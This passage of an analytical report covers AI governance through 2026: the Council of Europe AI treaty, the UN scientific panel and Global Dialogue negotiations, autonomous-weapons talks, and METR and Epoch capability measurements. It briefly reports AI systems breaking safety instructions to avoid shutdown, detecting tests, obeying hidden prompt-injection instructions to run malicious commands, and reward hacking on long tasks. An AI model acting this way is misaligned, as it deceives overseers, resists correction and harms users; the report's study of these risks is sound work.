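Convention 108, the Council of Europe's treaty on data protection, is a good precedent because it also set general principles for a technology that was changing quickly. It opened for signature on 28 January 1981 and entered into force 1,707 days later, on 1 October 1985. On 5 December 2026, the AI treaty had been open for signature for 821 days. It could enter into force as late as May 2029 and still match Convention 108, so ratification is not unusually slow for this organisation, though a pace that was normal in the 1980s may not be fast enough for AI.

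Convention 108 also supports the main defence of the AI treaty's general wording. The drafters say they wrote the principles in general terms so that governments could apply them in rapidly changing conditions. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, MIA's *North Macedonia signs CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the treaty as designed to "stand the test of time". Convention 108 predates the web and smartphones, but its basic rules, such as that personal data should be accurate and that people should be able to see the data held about them, still make sense. Unlike the US Congress in the Clean Air Act, the drafters of the AI treaty also tied no duty to a technical standard that might soon change.

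Still, Convention 108 did need updating, and a protocol to modernise it opened for signature in October 2018. Moldova ratified the protocol only in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's list for that month. General principles may last for decades, but changing them requires another slow round of ratification. The AI treaty has the same weakness, because an ordinary amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The drafters thought major changes would need a separate protocol, which governments would then have to ratify.

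General wording can also be strong. The rule that people should know when they are dealing with a machine would apply as well to a simple program from 1990 as to a frontier model, and officials can tell what it requires. The duty to promote reliability "as appropriate" is no more durable and gives officials little guidance. The phrase "as appropriate" lets governments do less, and the treaty would age just as well without it. The option to rely on voluntary measures for companies, which was included to win support, does not make the treaty last longer either.

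### What the concessions bought

Critics argue that the negotiators weakened the treaty to keep the United States in and got little for it. So far, they are right about the United States, because the other governments accepted looser rules on companies and have only an American signature in return. The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, under President Biden, but had not ratified it by December 2026. The Trump administration's hostility to regulation, which Vice President Vance expressed at the Paris summit, makes ratification unlikely.

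Every other country can also use the looser rules. Ukraine has chosen them, and a British government could apply them to Google DeepMind. If the negotiators had insisted on full coverage of companies and the United States had withdrawn, the treaty might now be stronger in several countries without being any weaker in the United States.

But a stricter treaty might also have lost Britain, Canada or Japan, though nobody can know because they never had to choose. Stricter terms would have made little difference in the EU, where the AI Act applies to companies anyway. The EU's declaration covers any company that puts AI systems on the EU market, including American ones, so those companies are not entirely outside the treaty's reach even though the United States has not ratified it. Stricter terms also could not have bound the United States without its consent.

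The concession therefore probably weakened the treaty most in countries that signed it but have no AI law as broad as the EU's. A party may amend its declaration at any time without reopening the treaty, so a government that first chose voluntary measures could later apply the treaty's main duties to companies by notifying the Council of Europe's secretary general.

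## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

China, India and South Korea cannot yet join the Council of Europe's treaty, and most developing countries had no part in writing it. The United Nations, with 193 member states, is the obvious place for an arrangement that includes everyone. So far its members have agreed to set up a scientific panel to study AI and to meet once a year to discuss it.

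UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, the same day that Sunak proposed what became the International AI Safety Report. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, was published in September 2024. It recommended an international scientific panel that would produce annual reports and quarterly digests, and a twice-yearly policy dialogue. It also proposed an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The body considered a new agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend one at that stage.

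Governments took up the first two ideas within days. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, in which they decided to establish a scientific panel and start a global dialogue. They moved this quickly because diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months while the advisers worked. The Compact is not a treaty, and it did not specify who would sit on the panel or who would choose them. Governments settled that in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

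| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Days since the Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | – | – |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | 338 | 338 |
| Appointment of the 40 members | 12 February 2026 | 170 | 508 |
| Preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 139 | 647 |
| First Global Dialogue opens | 6 July 2026 | 5 | 652 |

Guterres said at the launch of the preliminary report that the panel had delivered "in record time", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). That is a fair description of the scientists' work, which took 139 days, but governments and UN officials had taken 508 days to agree on the panel's terms and fill its seats.

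The UN process produced its first scientific report 979 days after 26 October 2023, and the British process produced its first after 204. The comparison is a little unfair, because Britain could commission a report without asking the General Assembly, and Guterres's advisers started with a much broader question. But Bengio led the writing of the British report and co-chaired the UN one, so writing speed can't explain much of the difference.

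### What the 2025 negotiations changed

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The first date listed in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* is 17 January 2025, 117 days after the Compact. Measured from that first date, the negotiation took 221 days.

The United Nations' first outline, the *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) of 28 February, envisaged an ambitious panel that would look ahead, give early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. The first full text, the zero draft, followed in March. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a panel run by 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General, with help from 40 advisers elected by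 the General Assembly. The first Dialogue was planned for New York in September 2025, ten months before it eventually took place.

| Draft (2025) | Who chooses the panel | What the panel produces | What governments try to agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General (20 experts) and Assembly (40 advisers) | Timely outputs, including an annual report | Nothing; the co-chairs write a summary |
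| First revision, 15 May | Independent committee of 20 | Timely assessments, including an annual report | Declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | One annual report, with briefs | Chapter in the Compact's review |
| Third revision, 24 June | Same | Same | Separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Same | Same | Negotiated declaration |
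| Final text, 26 August | Same | Same | "Common understandings", through consultations |

The first revision was the most far-reaching version and would have given AI a standing political forum at the UN. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, it would have created a Plenary on AI under the General Assembly. The plenary would have met twice a year, discussed the panel's work and elected half of the committee that chose the panel's members. Twenty days later, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* dropped the plenary, the committee and the declaration.

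Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that followed the talks, called the second revision a clear regression in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) because it gave governments more say over the panel and outsiders less room in the Dialogue. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, could not support the revision either, but for nearly the opposite reason. They wanted governments to have the leading role and developing countries to get more help writing their own AI policies.

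Later drafts included concessions to each side. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the third revision required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the previous text had only encouraged. It also barred UN employees from the panel and allowed no more than two members of any nationality. The fourth revision replaced the nationality limit with one on affiliation, and the final text has both. Developing countries got a longer passage on computing power and skills.

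The task assigned to governments kept changing until the end of the negotiations. According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the main change in July was a plan for intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration about AI governance. Costa Rica and Spain then put the text under a silence procedure, in which a draft passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Their letter (United Nations, 2025) set the deadline at 1 p.m. the next day. Someone evidently objected, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August. The text the Assembly adopted had a round of consultations in place of the declaration.

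The negotiations therefore made the panel's members more independent but narrowed their task. Negotiators dropped the early warnings and the word "capabilities", which the zero draft had listed alongside opportunities, risks and impacts. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had asked for a panel that only gathered and explained existing knowledge, and had praised the small expert committee as agile enough to keep up with innovation (ICC, 2025). The negotiations limited the panel to existing research but removed the small committee. The drafts don't show who asked for either change.

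### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they write one report that is "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", wording close to what the IPCC uses for climate science. They can report, for example, that existing tests no longer distinguish between the best AI models, but they are not supposed to tell governments to require better tests. They can add thematic briefs when they think it necessary, which is the only provision for reacting to events between annual reports. Under the resolution, they work from existing research, and companies are not required to share anything with them.

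The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN event. Ministers, companies, researchers and campaigners take part. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The Dialogue cannot make rules or negotiate a treaty. It also has little time for debate. Five-minute speeches from each of the 163 delegations at the first meeting would have taken more than thirteen hours.

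Funding is also limited. The Secretary-General must support both bodies from existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, as long as these are made public.

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, a limit that negotiators tightened in stages. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Compact. The third revision applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the fourth extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do.

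Global Partners Digital had worried that such a limit would exclude systems with both civilian and military uses. The panel has read it more narrowly. Its members left out weapons and military uses of chemistry and biology, but they covered the possibility that private individuals could use AI to make a pathogen. They also devoted two pages to AI that finds flaws in software, a capability that militaries also want.

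### From consensus to a recorded vote

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The EU's speaker, quoted in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, welcomed the consensus as a strong signal that the UN was still relevant. The United States did not ask for a vote on the AI text, but the same morning it asked for one on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

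Less than six months later, the United States did ask for a vote. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

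The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the panel was chosen. Ukraine objected only to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom its representative linked to a state-owned bank.

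The first American objection is hard to reconcile with the text, because a panel that may not prescribe anything and a meeting that ends in a summary take no authority from anyone. The complaint about transparency is stronger. Guterres picked his list from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The independent appointment committee in the first revision would have made that choice less dependent on him, but governments had dropped it in June 2025. Britain, which voted for the panel, also seemed to think that the members still had to earn trust, and urged them to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement.

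Governments approved the panel's terms in August 2025 and its forty members in February 2026, so the figures do not show that support for the same decision fell from 193 countries to 117. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Only the United States changed its position, but it has the most frontier developers, and two of the forty members are American.

### The panel's findings on capabilities and safeguards

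Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel's *Preliminary Report* warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

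Security provides the most concrete case. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month before 2026, but fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced AI models. One model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders found these flaws first, but an attacker with the same model could have found them too. The panel noted that companies had decided among themselves who should get access to the models.

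The panel describes problems with safeguards more often than it measures them. There is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the results that governments see. One of the few figures is that attackers got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents that the agents read.

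The warning is plausible but goes slightly further than the panel's data support. The panel can say how fast capabilities are growing but, like the International AI Safety Report, has no comparable rate for safeguards. The two reports are not independent confirmations, because Bengio led both and the panel cites the International AI Safety Report for some of its main statements about safety, including the dilemma that evidence may arrive too late to act on.

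The panel acknowledged that its evidence dates quickly. On a set of AI research tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on work of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The panel told readers to treat this result as the least AI could do, because models had improved since the test. There are also signs of haste. The summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945 without naming a country, while the main text uses 1940 and specifies that the figure is for the United States.

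The panel's more original contribution is about countries that have no frontier developer. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Most governments cannot inspect the systems their citizens use, and those systems may not work for people who speak smaller languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". Such errors are a safety problem today for a health ministry in the region, though a report that concentrated on frontier risks would probably leave them out.

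According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, he and Ressa said the report makes no policy recommendations so that nobody could politicise it. The resolution had already ruled out such recommendations, but the report doesn't quite keep to this. The panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which reads as advice to legislators. It also calls the AI summits and the institute network partial and ad hoc, and suggests the UN as a promising place for a more continuous dialogue between governments and developers. That may be right, but a UN panel may be inclined to favour the UN.

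The panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary commitments, but little evidence about which of them work. A government could therefore act quickly and still not know whether it had achieved anything. The panel's members plan a brief on the subject.

Guterres left the prescribing to himself. His message to governments on 1 July was "Do not wait."

### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

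Governments had five days to read the report before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more countries attended than had endorsed any of the summit declarations.

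The discussions covered AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the priorities, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes a session where Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, argued that the lack of capacity to oversee AI is among the least-discussed divides. A country may have access to a model but nobody who can check it.

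The formal result was the co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI is promising for development, provided that its risks are weighed and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Large gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills remain, and closing them needs sustained investment.
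- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

It is difficult to imagine a government that would object to any of these, and no government has to do anything because of them.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that six months of preparatory consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The respondents were not a random sample, but the split helps explain why the UN has so far produced more about access to AI than about restraining it, since the governments that make up its majority are mostly asking for more AI.

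The United States took part despite its vote in February. It sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In a later discussion, which Tanner and her co-authors summarise without naming the speakers, several participants saw the first real chance for governments of the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the talk abstract and could not see what would come next.

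China is also setting up its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and about a year later 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. The UN took about as long to get from the Compact to its resolution, but had to satisfy far more countries. No Western government signed China's agreement, and some of the participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise considered the organization largely symbolic.

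### New York in 2027 and the Compact's review

The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, with a new report from the panel. Unlike the co-chairs in Geneva, its co-chairs have to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". This requirement is what remains of the declaration that negotiators dropped in 2025. Governments will be trying for the first time in this process to agree on the substance of AI governance rather than on how to discuss it.

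Whatever they agree on goes into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and her co-authors say the review coincides with the New York meeting, but the resolution places it in the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, three years after the Compact was adopted.

At the review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The panel's members are appointed until February 2029, but the resolution specifies only the 2026 and 2027 Dialogues. Guterres, who has pushed for both the panel and the Dialogue, leaves office at the end of 2026, so they will need another advocate in the Secretariat.

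### The talks on autonomous weapons

Military AI has its own forum, where progress has been slower than in any other process covered here. Governments have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since the mid-2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision.

Guterres had called for a legally binding agreement by 2026. Before the convention's November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with countries agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but not committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant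 achievement but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said diplomats are "very slow", and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

The reason is the rules more than the diplomats who work under them. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement, and several are developing the weapons in question. The General Assembly can decide by majority. If it had needed consensus in February 2026, the United States alone could have blocked the appointment of the scientific panel's members.

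Most countries at the Geneva talks supported work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. They could try to negotiate one elsewhere by majority vote, as the General Assembly did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined. A ban negotiated this way might be ready sooner, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they ratified it.

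## How far frontier AI advanced from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, GPT-4 had roughly an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person three and a half minutes. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the same chance on tasks that take twelve hours. Both estimates come from METR, the group that compared the companies' safety frameworks. Its chart of these estimates is probably the best-known picture of AI progress, though the recent values are much less certain than the early ones.

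### From timed humans to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what scores on ordinary AI tests meant in the real world. A model that scores 80% on an exam may still be unable to do a morning's work. A time horizon is expressed in human working time, which is easier to understand.

METR first measures how long tasks take people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If one person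 takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

The model then attempts each of 228 tasks six to eight times, working inside software that lets it run commands and use tools. Each attempt either passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating and change the score if necessary.

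The last step turns thousands of passes and failures into one number. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be rearranged as follows:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

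Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For one-hour tasks, t/h is 0.25, so the curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. The model's 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, is one hour.

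Real curves can be shallower. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, so someone who needed it to succeed four times in five could rely on it only for tasks about a tenth as long.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on individual tasks varies. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task. An employee who already knew the code would often be faster, so a two-hour task in METR's suite may correspond to less than two hours of that employee's work.

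### Values from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
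| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| GPT-5.2* | 11 December 2025 | about 5.9 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 5 February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early)* | 7 April 2026 (restricted) | at least 16 h | – |

The values up to Opus 4.5 are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks in January. The rows with an asterisk reflect a correction METR made on 3 March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, gives the values for GPT-5.2 and Mythos Preview.

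METR's fitting method had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizon estimates for strong models. Removing the penalty lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The January estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably somewhat too high, while the error affected older models less. The correction is smaller than the uncertainty METR had already reported.

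The twelve-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the model could already do nearly everything in the test suite. She does not take the twelve-hour figure literally, but she still thought it showed that she had been too cautious. In January 2026 she had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within two months, she considered that forecast much too conservative.

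On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results, which says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is around 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra had thought likely. This figure comes from a different set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

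METR reported in April 2026 that AI agents had rebuilt a 16,000-line program, one of several coding tasks in the MirrorCode benchmark that would take a person weeks.

### Why there are two doubling times

Opus 4.6 came out 1,059 days after GPT-4 and had a horizon about 205 times as long, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 138 days. METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a trend to many models instead of comparing two, so that one unusual model cannot determine the result.

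| Models included | Data | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original tasks | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Since 2023 | Original tasks | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Since 2023 | New tasks, January 2026 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Since 2023 | New tasks, after the March correction | 129 days | 104–158 |
| Since 2024 | New tasks, January 2026 | 89 days | – |

The familiar doubling time of seven months is the 196 days in the top row. It is measured from GPT-2, a 2019 model with a time horizon of two seconds, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Kwa and his co-authors already suspected that the doubling time had shortened to four months in 2024, but they had data on only a few models. Metavert gives a post-2023 doubling time of 129 days, a little over four months.

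A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6 times in a year and 48 times in three years, while one that doubles every 129 days grows about seven times in a year and almost 360 times in three. The interval around the 129-day estimate allows for between fivefold and elevenfold growth each year.

The post-2023 trend is better for a comparison with governance since 2023. The older figure also averages in four years before any of the summits took place, when models went from two-second tasks to tasks of a few minutes.

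But some of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the tasks. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. The January estimate of the doubling time is 65 days shorter than the original seven-month figure. About 30 of those days come from leaving out models released before 2023, and the other 35 come from changing the tasks and, to a lesser extent, which models were included. METR considers the new suite an improvement, and it probably is, but the revised estimates don't reflect any change in the models' capabilities.

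The 89-day figure implies faster growth but rests on fewer models. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the length of tasks was doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days) in November 2026. This falls within the interval around the 129-day estimate, so there is no good evidence yet that growth has slowed or sped up since METR's correction.

### How much the numbers depend on METR's choices

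METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizon took people eight hours or less. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest, partly because the people it hired had to stop after eight hours. No task is longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measured time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

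Even timed tasks have uncertain lengths. METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest listed lengths are often overestimates, which makes the best models look better than they are. METR's rough correction would cut the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

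The shape of the fitted curve can also affect time horizons in odd ways. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The resulting hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine because the fitted curve became much steeper and crossed 50% earlier. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.

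About 15% of the tasks are public, so a company could in principle train on them. Without these tasks, Opus 4.6's result drops from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, a much larger change than for other models. Almost all of the drop comes from a few tasks about improving AI systems, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model was also good at similar work elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result.

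Some apparent successes come from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Metavert reports that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. METR tries to catch these before publishing, but reviewers can miss subtle cases. The problem is worst on long tasks, where the task suite already has the least data.

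METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same proportion leaves the doubling time unchanged. The analyst could not test one possible exception. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it may have underestimated the length of those tasks, and the true doubling time would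 be different.

The amount of progress a doubling of the time horizon represents also depends on task length. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

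If Fithian is right, the models' abilities improved faster in 2025 than in 2024, even though the horizon grew slightly more slowly. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew twelvefold in 287 days, mostly in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. It grew another twelvefold in the 346 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, but in the range where longer tasks are harder.

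### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon relies on one organisation's tasks, so a measure built from other tests is useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index links older and newer benchmarks because a benchmark stops being useful once every good model gets nearly full marks, and a new one usually has no results for older models.

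The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose GPT-4 took an easy test and a medium one, and a model from 2026 took the medium test and a hard one. The two models can be compared through the medium test, which both took. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the technique and notes that it could also detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, for instance if AI began to automate AI research.

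Epoch's capabilities scale uses arbitrary units. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, 150, according to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the previous trend. That is 24 points more than GPT-5, released 15 months earlier, or a rise of about 19 points a year.

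The index is therefore consistent with METR's finding that progress has been rapid and has not slowed. The index is partly independent evidence because it includes mathematics, science and other subjects that METR's suite mostly leaves out, but the same companies train their models to do well on both kinds of test.

Small differences on the index don't mean much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model a score of 166, while the November newsletter gave it 169, probably because Epoch updates its estimates as new results arrive. At 14 points a year, that three-point difference equals more than two months of progress. A single score also hides what each model is good at. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics, then a record, but only 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

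The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally* objects more fundamentally that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because a small rise in score may bring a huge change in what a model can do, or almost none. If so, a claim that AI gained "14 points" or "three doublings" in a year is less meaningful than it sounds. This is a fair warning against assuming that equal steps on either scale are equal gains in capability, but we can still say that models passed particular milestones by particular dates.

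### Proofs of open problems

AI reached several such milestones in mathematics in late 2026. By October, it was solving problems that nobody had solved before, whereas even the very hard problems in FrontierMath have answers that people already know.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a conjecture about the limits of approximation that the mathematician Subhash Khot posed in 2002. Suppose an organiser has to split a crowd into two groups, separating as many pairs of enemies as possible. Researchers believe that no fast method can always find the best split, but a well-known algorithm always separates at least about 88% as many pairs as the best split would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as finding the best split, and it has similar consequences for many other problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer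 scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI also provided a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, so it did more than combine known techniques.

Twenty days later, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems; the other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. In a November report by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, five outside experts accepted the proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it relies on. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also made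 with AI that month.

These results don't fit on METR's chart, because no person had ever finished the task and any human completion time would be a guess. They also don't show that AI could do every job that takes people decades. Proofs are unusual in that a computer can check every step, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures without a person checking them.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

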